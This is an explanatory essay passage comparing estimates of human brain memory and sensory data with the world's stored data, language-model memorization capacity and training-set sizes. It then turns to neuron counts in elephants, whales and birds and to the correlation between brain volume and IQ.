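A more serious problem is that the brain has to recover a memory through the firing of its neurons, whereas someone with a microscope can read the size of each synapse directly. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes the states a synapse could take from the information a network can store and safely retrieve.

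A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory in which every neuron connects to every other. With 1,000 neurons, it has about a million connections but can reliably recall only about 138 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or 0.14 bits per connection. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would hold 1.7 terabytes. Real brains may use their synapses more efficiently, and according to the same paper, they can also store information in the pattern of where new synapses grow.

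*On human nanoscale synaptome* describes a brain by listing the two neurons that each synapse joins and, in more detailed versions, the synapse's position and size. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, so just listing which neurons are connected would take about 1 to 9 petabytes. The microscope images of the cubic millimetre of human brain mentioned earlier take up 1.4 petabytes. Images of a whole brain would need well over a zettabyte, but almost all of that data would describe tissue rather than memories.

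The highest estimate of the brain's storage capacity, 7.48 × 10^18 bytes (about 7.5 exabytes), comes from a whole-brain model in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025). Ma and Guo simulated small clusters of neurons, which they call neural spheres, and propose that the brain stores information as repeating patterns of activity. With five neurons, 94% of the 221,551 starting conditions they tried led to a repeating pattern.

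This estimate is hard to believe. It amounts to 60,000 bits for each of 10^15 synapses, and it relies on simulations that are tiny compared with a brain. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients usually keep their memories, so long-term memory can't depend on continuous electrical activity. Ma and Guo argue that their figure is consistent with Landauer's principle, but that principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase information, not the amount a system can store.

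### Eight billion memories against the world's data

The table multiplies each estimate by 8 billion people and compares the result with the 2025 datasphere of 2.2 × 10^23 bytes and with the roughly 1.6 × 10^22 bytes that the world's devices could store.

| Estimate for one person | Bytes per person | Bytes for 8 billion people | Human memory ÷ datasphere | Human memory ÷ storage capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
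| Landauer's memory tests | 1.25 × 10^8 | 10^18 | 1/220,000 | 1/16,000 |
| 10^14 synapses, 0.14 bits each | 1.7 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1/16 | 0.9 |
| 10^14 synapses, 4.7 bits each | 5.9 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^23 | 2.2 | 29 |
| One petabyte | 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | 37 | 500 |
| Ma and Guo | 7.48 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^28 | 275,000 | 3.7 million |

The date when data overtakes human memory is equally uncertain. By Landauer's figure for one person's memory, it had happened by 1986, when the world's devices could store about four times as much as its 4.9 billion people remembered. If each person's memory holds a petabyte, the datasphere would pass human memory in about 2041, provided it kept growing at the 25% a year that IDC forecasts up to 2029.

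Whether human memory exceeds the world's stored data depends on whether "memory" means capacity or content. The petabyte figure estimates how much a brain could hold, so it should be compared with the capacity of the world's storage devices. People's combined capacity is 500 times larger. Landauer's figure estimates how much a person actually remembers, so it should be compared with the content people have kept. If a tenth of the world's storage held original material, that would still be about 1,600 times as much as 8 billion people remember.

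Adding up people's memories also counts the same knowledge many times. Over a billion people know that Paris is the capital of France, and the total includes that fact once for each of them.

### Popular Science's headline

The full headline of Popular Science's 2011 article *All the Digital Data In the World* says that this data "Is Equivalent to One Human Brain". But Hilbert and López compared computing speed, not data, with a brain, and the article quotes their comparison correctly near the end.

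The headline is wrong by a wide margin on every estimate in the table. The 295 exabytes stored worldwide in 2007 would fill 295,000 brains at a petabyte each, 2.4 trillion at Landauer's figure, and 39 even at Ma and Guo's figure.

Smaller mistakes are also easy to miss, because hardly anyone has a feel for numbers this large. Scientific American quotes Hilbert as saying first that the 295 exabytes are about a third of what one person's DNA can store, and later in the same interview that the DNA can store 300 times as much. Hilbert and López's own inputs give about 150 times as much. Trazzi and Yampolskiy estimate that storage for a brain's 10^15 bits would cost about $50,000 at 5 cents per gigabyte, but that is the price for 10^15 bytes. Storage for 10^15 bits would cost about $6,250.

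In the same interview, Hilbert said he did not mean that a computer with as many instructions per second as a brain would be as intelligent.

### Why more data isn't more knowledge

The DNA comparison also counts duplicate data. Hilbert and López multiply 60 trillion cells by 3 billion base pairs and 2 bits per pair to get 4.5 × 10^22 bytes, but nearly all of this is the same 750 megabytes, copied into every cell. Data on computers is less repetitive, but Larini says only a tenth of it is original.

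The same content can also take different amounts of space. An hour-long lecture takes about a gigabyte as video and about 54 kilobytes as a transcript, although a student could learn nearly as much from either. Even the transcript takes more space than it needs. Computers usually store each letter in 8 bits, but the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text contains only about 1 bit of information per letter, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before.

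Even with perfect compression, the amount of data would not measure knowledge. A file of random digits has no pattern, so it can't be compressed, and Hilbert and López's method would count every bit of it even though nobody learns anything from reading it.

Stored information is also useless until someone finds and applies it. IDC reports that many organisations suspect that old data they have never analysed has value. A hard drive holding every medical textbook can't diagnose a patient, but a doctor can, even after forgetting most of the sentences she read as a student.

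### What a language model's weights can hold

A language model is a better comparison with human memory than a hard drive is, because it can use the knowledge stored in its parameters, also called weights.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's weights can hold by training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can be predicted only by memorising it. They increased the amount of data until the amount memorised stopped rising. For GPT-type models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A parameter usually takes up 16 bits of computer memory, and storing it in 32 bits raised the limit only slightly.

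Other experiments give lower figures. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. Shortening the weights to 8 bits after training did not lower the limit, but shortening them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used examples with random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the earlier measurements as 2 to 4 bits, but the limit depends on the model and on what it stores.

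These limits apply to what a model can reproduce, so they are closer to Landauer's method than to estimates based on synapse sizes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 280 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, could hold Landauer's 10^9 bits. A model with a trillion parameters could hold about 100 to 450 gigabytes, depending on the limit used. That is 800 to 3,600 times Landauer's figure for a person, but less than a two-thousandth of a petabyte. Morris and colleagues tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so the trillion-parameter figures assume that the limit per parameter stays the same in models hundreds of times larger.

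Facts take up less space than the text that contains them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which together contain 20.5 billion words. A model that stores 3.6 bits per parameter would need about 27 billion parameters to memorise Wikipedia's 12 gigabytes of compressed text word for word.

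Running out of memory capacity can be useful. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise individual examples until their capacity is full. When they train on more data than they can store, they memorise less of each example and begin to learn patterns that also apply to new ones.

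## Training text against what a child sees and hears

Language models learn from far more words than any person hears or reads. But a child also learns by looking, and by some estimates the visual data a child takes in by age four exceeds all the text a model trains on.

### Counting words

Companies that let anyone download their models often publish the size of the training set. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens, Z.ai trained GLM-5 (2026) on 28.5 trillion, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 (2025) on about 36 trillion. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so these sets hold roughly 12 to 27 trillion words, although some of the data is code or text generated by other models.

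Recordings in family homes suggest that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 8 to 28 million by the age of four and 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, uses a round 100 million for a twelve-year-old. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberate overestimate of 105 million for a four-year-old, which assumes the child hears 100 words a minute, 12 hours a day, every day. Kimi K2's training set is still about 110,000 times larger than that.

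Someone who reads for an hour a day at 250 words a minute reads about 330 million words in 60 years, which isn't enough to close the gap with training text.

### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2024 that words are the wrong thing to count. He gave his figures in an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, lists the steps:

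training text = 10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes

child's vision = 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second ≈ 10^15 bytes

The 16,000 hours are a child's waking time over four years, about 11 hours a day. Each eye sends its signals to the brain through an optic nerve with about a million fibres. By these figures, the child has taken in 50 times as much data as the model, even though a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish the model's training text. LeCun concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing the world and acting in it, and that text alone can't produce human-level intelligence.

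In LeCun's later figures, the child's lead has almost disappeared. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as putting the training text at 10^14 bytes, or 400,000 years of reading, and the optic nerve's data rate at about one megabyte a second instead of 20. At that rate, 16,000 hours of vision come to about 6 × 10^13 bytes. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives both totals as about 10^14 bytes, so its figures don't support its headline.

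LeCun's figure for the training text grew for two reasons. At the reading speed in the first version, a person could read about 23 trillion tokens in 400,000 years, more than twice the original number. He also seems to have changed the number of bytes per token. Two bytes are enough to store a token's number in a vocabulary of up to 65,536 entries, but the token's letters take up about four.

The change on the child's side is harder to justify from the anatomy, because the number of fibres is the same. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) calculate that the fibres can fire an average of 50 spikes a second under very strong stimulation. Each spike carries about 2 bits, so a fibre can carry up to 100 bits, or about 12 bytes, a second. LeCun's original figure of 10 bytes a second is close to that maximum.

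The eyes normally send much less data. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded from the retinas of guinea pigs and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 megabytes for both eyes. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* also found an estimate closer to 2 megabytes a second than to 20. The later version is the better estimate of what a child's eyes send, but by that estimate the child receives no more data than the model.

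### From a billion bits a second to ten

Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, compared how much information reaches the senses with how much a person uses. For the senses they started with the cones, the light-detecting cells that people rely on in daylight. A cone's voltage varies over a range of about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, and it can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives

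20 × log2(100^2) ≈ 270 bits a second.

The cones in one eye, about 6 million of them, produce a total of 1.6 billion bits a second. The retina compresses this data at least tenfold before sending it to the optic nerve.

For behaviour, they estimated how many different outcomes a person could choose between in a given time. A skilled typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 letters a second. At Shannon's figure of about 1 bit per letter, that is about 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this counts which key the typist presses but not how hard, because pressing harder doesn't change the text.

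Tasks that involve little movement give similar results. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspected it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second, and the record holder for memorising binary digits about 5. Other published estimates are higher, at 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for naming objects in drawings. Lawrence uses 60 as the maximum for talking or reading. These differences are small compared with the factor of 100 million between the data rates of the cones and the typist.

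Critics dispute what the lower figure covers. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals that keep people upright and help them recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He accepted the argument for conscious tasks. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calculates that describing the body's posture alone takes about 465 bits a second. Angle works for Paradromics, which develops brain implants, and Zheng and Meister argue that such implants have little to offer a person who can speak. But his point about posture doesn't depend on whether the implants are useful. A dancer's posture is part of the task, and Zheng and Meister admit that they have no good way to measure dancing.

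The table applies five rates to LeCun's 16,000 hours and compares each total with 10^14 bytes of text.

| What counts as the child's data | Bits per second | Bytes in 16,000 hours | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals in the cones of both eyes | 3.2 billion | 2.3 × 10^16 | 230 times as much |
| Optic nerves, LeCun in 2024 | 160 million | 1.2 × 10^15 | 12 times as much |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's later figure | 8 million | 5.8 × 10^13 | about half as much |
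| Body posture, Angle | 465 | 3.3 × 10^9 | 1/30,000 |
| Choices in a task, Zheng and Meister | 10 | 7.2 × 10^7 | 1/1,400,000 |

The last row overstates the model's lead over the child, because the text total includes the predictable part of the letters, which Zheng and Meister removed from their figure for a typist. At 1 bit per letter, the text holds about 10^14 bits and the child has handled about 6 × 10^8. The ratio is about 170,000, which is close to the ratio in words.

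### Which of those bits teach a child anything

A rate of 10 bits a second describes how fast people make choices, but a child may learn from things that call for no choice. Zheng and Meister answer this objection by citing an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The stripes limited the angles a kitten saw to about 40 degrees out of 180, so even a brain that learned this perfectly would have gained only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. The brain also doesn't need to learn this separately for each part of the scene, because it can use the same circuit everywhere.

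But stripes are unusually simple to learn. ResNet-152 also applies the same weights across the whole picture, but still needs about 60 million of them to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Nobody has shown that a child can learn to recognise people, animals and furniture from a few bits.

Better evidence suggests that most of the bytes in the upper rows don't matter much. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in a comment on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that people born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else. By his rough estimate, vision supplies more than 99% of the data that reaches the brain. If the quantity of sensory data explained human intelligence, losing nearly all of it should do far more damage. Blind children still touch things, move around and hear a cup break when they drop it, so LeCun could still be right that a mind needs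 contact with a physical world, but his byte count doesn't help show that.

His own research also suggests that raw byte counts overstate how much there is to learn. LeCun told Fridman that his colleagues had spent ten years trying to train networks to predict the next frames of a video, with little success. If a camera pans across a room, no network can predict the texture of a carpet that hasn't come into view. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the missing part and ignores such details. According to Le, LeCun regards the repetition in video as an advantage, since a learner can predict one part of a scene from another only if the two are related. The repetition is a good reason to train on video, but it also inflates his byte count.

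Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed. For example, "Ice is slippery" takes up 15 bytes and can prevent a fall. LeCun replied that language describes the world only approximately, and that people don't use words to imagine how a bottle would look if they turned it. He noted that language models could pass the bar exam, but no AI system could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can.

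Machines also have plenty of video to learn from. People upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, or 16,000 hours in about half an hour. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts a child's vision should also count the pictures used to train current models, which LeCun's text total leaves out.

According to the LessWrong essay, everything a child experiences, if converted into tokens, would plausibly match or exceed a leading model's training data. That estimate seems high. A twelve-year-old has been awake for roughly 60,000 hours, so reaching 30 trillion tokens would take about 140,000 tokens a second. Current models typically use a few hundred to a few thousand tokens for a picture. At 1,000 tokens each, the child would need to take in about 140 separate pictures a second.

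### Models raised on a child's share

A more direct test is to give a model only as much data as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge has done this with text since 2023. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two standard tracks, which limit training text to fewer than 10 million and fewer than 100 million words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) states that competitors may go through the text ten times and use as much computation as they like.

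Only part of the text is what a child would hear. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), 39% of the first round's material was suitable for children, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. GPT-BERT won the 2024 round by combining two training methods, predicting the next word and filling in hidden ones. It passed about 81% of the pairs after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people agree with the answer key about 89% of the time. In the first round, the winner beat Llama 2 on the combined score, although Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens.

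GPT-BERT did much worse on EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the world, such as where an object ends up after somebody moves it. It scored about 55% with the smaller training set and 58% with the larger one, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of words a child encounters therefore seems to be enough to learn most of English grammar but not much common sense, at least with the methods tried so far. This fits LeCun's view that children learn about objects mainly by handling and watching them.

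AMLM, the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks, fills in hidden words and changes which words it hides as training goes on. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth round, which keeps both standard tracks and adds one that combines English, Dutch and Chinese. Other researchers ran a separate competition in Chinese, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026).

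In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on pictures and speech together. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of his waking life. The recordings provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and the network was trained to match each utterance with the frames that went with it. The researchers then tested whether it could pick which of four pictures matched a word. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 67% on the same test.

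That test used 22 categories and pictures from the same child's recordings. The network's accuracy fell to 35% on plain photographs of 64 kinds of object, most of them unlike anything in the video. The network learned a few dozen nouns and no grammar, so it was far behind a two-year-old. But the child had 100 times as much experience, and he could point at things and ask for them.

In another 2024 study, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on up to 200 hours of such video, without speech. On object recognition tests, the best networks did about 70% as well as a network trained on ImageNet's photographs. Neither study's networks started with any specific knowledge of faces, objects or words.

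### If intelligence means learning quickly

The gap in words matters most to people who define intelligence by how fast a system learns. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests, proposed such a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to ranking systems by skill alone, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough data. For a fixed level of skill, his formula comes down to

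intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)].

Generalising is harder when a task differs more from anything the system has met before. If two students with the same starting knowledge reach the same mark in algebra, one after 20 exercises and the other after 2,000, Chollet would call the first more intelligent. By this definition, a model that needs 100,000 times as many words as a child to learn the same language is much less intelligent than the child, unless the child started with much more knowledge.

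Evolution may have given the child some knowledge, which Chollet's formula counts as prior knowledge. The LessWrong essay cites a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues that shows how much such knowledge can help. They gave people a simple video game with ladders, keys and monsters, which most finished in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognise them, finishing took more than 20 minutes. A learning program with no prior knowledge of such objects did about as well with most of the disguises as without them.

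But people learn about ladders and keys after they are born, so the experiment can't separate the contributions of evolution and childhood. It does show that it is unfair to compare an adult with an untrained network. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent 17 years learning how objects and people move.

Byrnes agrees but thinks this leaves the main puzzle unsolved. Nobody can train a general learning program on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If that were possible, he argues, companies would have done it instead of collecting billions of miles of driving data. The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though nobody has tried it.

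Another reply is that pretrained language models can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example, or a new programming tool after being given its manual. The essay compares this to a child who hears the word "zebra" once and remembers it, because the child already knows what animals and stripes are. Rising scores on the ARC tests also support this reply. Whether such a model is efficient under Chollet's definition depends on how much of its training counts as experience. It looks very quick to learn if only the new example counts, but very slow if the trillions of tokens it was trained on beforehand are included. A comparison that leaves out those tokens should also leave out the child's first years.

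The model normally loses the new notation when the conversation ends because its weights haven't changed, while the child still knows the word a week later. Another commenter on the essay cites an estimate that even pretrained models need about 100 times as much additional data as people to learn a new skill.

Some researchers think the brain learns from so little because it is so large. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 gives a rough idea of how much size could help:

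loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When developers divide computation optimally between the two, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the parameter term. The data term could then be 1.82 times as large without raising the loss, which would reduce the text needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. A 100,000-fold gap would still be more than 10,000-fold. The formula comes from networks of up to about 16 billion parameters and might not hold for one the size of a brain, but it does not support the idea that size alone explains the difference.

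Extra computation can also replace data. Training a language model on the same text four times works almost as well as training it once on four times as much text. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, beat the human benchmark on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues used a similar approach in Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, a hundredth of what earlier systems had used. It practised entirely inside its own simulation of the game.

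Whether that makes a program as efficient as a person depends on whether imagined practice counts as experience, and Byrnes thinks it should. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, played about 40 million games, and he argues that this number would still matter if all but 100 of them had been simulated internally. A person replaying a chess game in his head is usually not paying attention to anything else, so his imagined games have to fit into the same waking hours as his real ones.

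## Larger brains in animals and in people

If people learn quickly because their brains are large, larger brains should generally be more capable. Animals offer a fairer test of this idea than computers do, because all brains are made of neurons and can be compared without converting spikes into FLOPs.

Animals with heavier brains are not always more intelligent. An African elephant's brain weighs about 4.6 kilograms, three times as much as a person's. Biologists often correct for body size with the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's brain weight divided by the weight expected for a body of that size. People have the highest EQ, at 7 or 8. But the African elephant's EQ of 1.3 is similar to a camel's or a squirrel's, and capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than the great apes, even though the apes are more flexible and capable. Some researchers therefore count neurons instead.

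### Counting an elephant's neurons

In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) used the isotropic fractionator method to count cells in the brain of one adult male elephant. They cut the right half of his brain into 381 pieces and ground them up in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Each cell has one nucleus, so they could work out the number of cells by counting nuclei in a small, well-mixed sample. To find what share of the cells were neurons, they used an antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons.

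For example, suppose a sample of 100 nanolitres contains 100 nuclei, and the whole suspension measures 50 millilitres. The tissue therefore had 50 million cells. If the antibody marks a fifth of the nuclei, 10 million of those cells were neurons.

Researchers counted the neurons in one half of an elephant's brain and doubled the result to get 257 billion, about three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as a person's but has only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many.

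Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons help control the trunk, which has no bones or joints to limit its movements. According to *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants*, the trunk contains about 90,000 muscle bundles.

The researchers conclude that human abilities result from the number of neurons in the cortex. Yet their paper begins with their earlier proposal to count the neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together. By that measure, an elephant has 256 billion relevant neurons and a person about 85 billion. The elephant's extra neurons may well serve its trunk, but the researchers excluded the cerebellum only after including it had ranked elephants above people.

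### A disputed count in whales

Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that long-finned pilot whales, a large species of dolphin, have 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. That is about twice as many as people have. They concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex can't explain why people are more capable than whales and dolphins.

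Researchers studied ten animals using stereology, which means counting cells at sample points in slices of tissue and scaling up by volume. They counted about 200 neurons in each animal. An earlier stereological study had found 12.8 billion neurons in the cortex of the minke whale.

Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used the isotropic fractionator on another minke whale and found only 3.2 billion neurons. They think the stereological studies sampled too little tissue. But counting 200 neurons should give a random error of only about 1/√200, or 7%, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales ranged from 29 to 46 billion, so a small sample alone would not explain a fourfold overestimate. Either the sampled spots were unrepresentative or the newer method missed neurons.

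The better argument for the low count is that the same group had predicted it. In *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (2014), they studied hoofed mammals, the closest living relatives of whales, and expected whales to follow the same pattern, which would give a pilot whale's cortex about 3 billion neurons, a twelfth of Mortensen's figure. The left half of the minke whale's brain still exists, so a stereological count of it could help settle the disagreement.

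Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues expect the minke whale's abilities to fall between those of monkeys and great apes if its neurons are otherwise equal to primate neurons, which they doubt. The whale's neurons have fewer branches and connection points than a giraffe's, and all of them contain a protein that may help warm the brain in cold water. The ranking is a prediction from the neuron count, since nobody had tested the whale's abilities.

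### Crows and parrots

Some birds do very well on cognitive tests despite their small brains. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues tested ravens' self-control by placing food inside a transparent tube. The ravens had to go round to the open end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. They did about as well as chimpanzees, whose brains are around 30 times heavier.

Kabadayi and colleagues suggested that neuron counts might explain the result. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues then counted the neurons in birds' brains. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. More of those neurons are in the forebrain. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the cortex, for each one in the cerebellum, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar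 circuit*. The average for mammals is 0.26.

| Animal | Brain weight (grams) | Neurons in cortex or pallium (billions) | Millions of these per gram of brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 | 1.2 | 85 |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 | 1.9 | 92 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 | 18 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 | 19 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6 to 7 | 14 |
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 | 11 |
| Minke whale, 2025 count | 2,684 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
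| Long-finned pilot whale, disputed count | 3,608 | 37.2 | 10 |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 5.6 | 1.2 |

Neuron counts explain part of the birds' success. A macaw has slightly more of these neurons than a rhesus monkey, although its brain weighs less than a quarter as much. But a chimpanzee has over five times as many as a raven, so neuron counts don't predict that the two would tie. The test may have been too easy to show a difference, since both got nearly everything right.

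Neurons are also arranged differently in birds and mammals. *NSF Workshop Report* describes the bird pallium as densely packed clusters, whereas the mammalian cortex has layers, although some sensory areas of the pallium also have layers and columns. Complex behaviour therefore does not require a six-layered cortex.

### Where size does predict ability

The best evidence that capacity matters comes from comparing species within one group. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues found that overall brain size predicted the cognitive abilities of non-human primates better than encephalization quotient (EQ) did. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 36 species, most of them primates, and found that absolute brain size best predicted performance.

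Brain size works better among primates partly because it is a good guide to their neuron numbers. Using N for the number of neurons in the cortex, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give these relationships:

- In primates, the weight of the cortex is proportional to N^1.09.
- In other mammals, it is proportional to N^1.58.

A cortex with ten times as many neurons is about 12 times heavier in primates but about 38 times heavier in other mammals. A primate with a cortex as heavy as the minke whale's would have about 36 billion neurons in it, compared with the whale's 3.2 billion.

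Birds show a similar pattern. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which species with more neurons in the pallium were more innovative. Brain size, both absolute and relative to the body, also predicted innovation, so the survey supports the idea that capacity helps but doesn't show that neuron number is the right measure of it.

### Choosing the measure after seeing the ranking

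Researchers have tried at least seven measures: brain weight, cortex weight, the cortex's share of the brain, how folded the cortex is, EQ, the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together, and the number in the cortex alone. The latest measure ranks people first, but this is weak evidence for it, because researchers tend to look for another measure when one ranks elephants or whales above people.

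A measure that has nothing to do with intelligence has a one in ten chance of ranking people first among ten species. With seven such measures that are also unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one ranks people first is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. The real measures overlap, which lowers that chance, but trying more of them still makes it more likely that one will rank people first by luck.

If Mortensen's pilot whale count turned out to be right, defenders of neuron counts could still point to the density of neurons, which is lower in these whales than in people, to how the neurons connect, or to the areas that combine information from several senses. Any of these might be the right explanation. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes the related criticism that attempts to link brain size to function depend on which variables researchers choose.

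A convincing test would choose the measure first and then predict the scores of untested species. The 2014 whale prediction did part of this, but it was about the number of neurons rather than what whales can do.

### Brain volume and test scores in people

Comparing people with each other avoids many of these problems, because their brains share the same basic design and they can all take the same tests. Researchers measure brain volume with MRI scans and report its correlation with test scores, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

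In 1991 the first MRI study of brain volume and IQ found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 students. Larger studies have found much weaker correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 in healthy people. Repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices of studies and methods gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37.

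Earlier estimates of the correlation between brain volume and IQ in people were probably too high because striking results are easier to publish. In a 2015 analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.30 in published results and 0.17 in unpublished ones.

In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by registering their analysis in advance. They used brain scans of 13,608 British adults from UK Biobank, a large health study, and adjusted for sex, age, height, social and economic status, and genetic ancestry. Brain volume correlated at 0.19 with reasoning scores and at 0.12 with education.

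The reasoning test behind the 0.19 correlation had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit. When people took it more than once, their scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69, and a noisy test makes any real relationship look weaker. The standard correction divides the result by the square root of the test's reliability, which would raise 0.19 to no more than about 0.25. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combined four tests into one score. It found a correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 people, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*.

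Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.04, or 4%, leaving 96% to other factors. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, quotes Nave's team as attributing 98% to other factors. The remaining 2% is probably what brain volume adds after adjusting for sex, height and the other variables.

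On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a correlation of 0.2 has these consequences:

- People whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average score 103 on average.
- Among people with the same brain volume, scores still have a standard deviation of 14.7.
- If we pick two people at random, the one with the larger brain has the higher score about 56% of the time.

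Differences between the sexes also show that brain volume determines little about intelligence. Men have substantially larger brains than women on average, but the average difference in intelligence is very small or zero. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of brain structure and connections make up for the difference in size.

Brain volume may not be a good measure of capacity even within one species, since brain weight didn't clearly explain the gap between the human neuron counts that Goriely compared. A larger brain might have larger cells or more supporting tissue instead of more neurons.

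### From neurons to chips

In both brains and machines, more capacity tends to help when the design stays the same, as it does among primates and in the scaling laws for language models. In both, a different organisation can also outweigh a large difference in size, as it does in ravens.

The human correlation can't be transferred to AI in the same way. Most adults' brains are within about a fifth of the average volume, whereas Grok 4's training used more than 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3's. A factor that explains 4% of the variation over a narrow range could matter far more over a wide one, so the small correlation in people doesn't show whether extra computing power does a lot or a little for AI. Growth and experience have also already organised an animal's neurons by the time it is tested, but a chip has its full FLOP/s before anyone writes a program for it.
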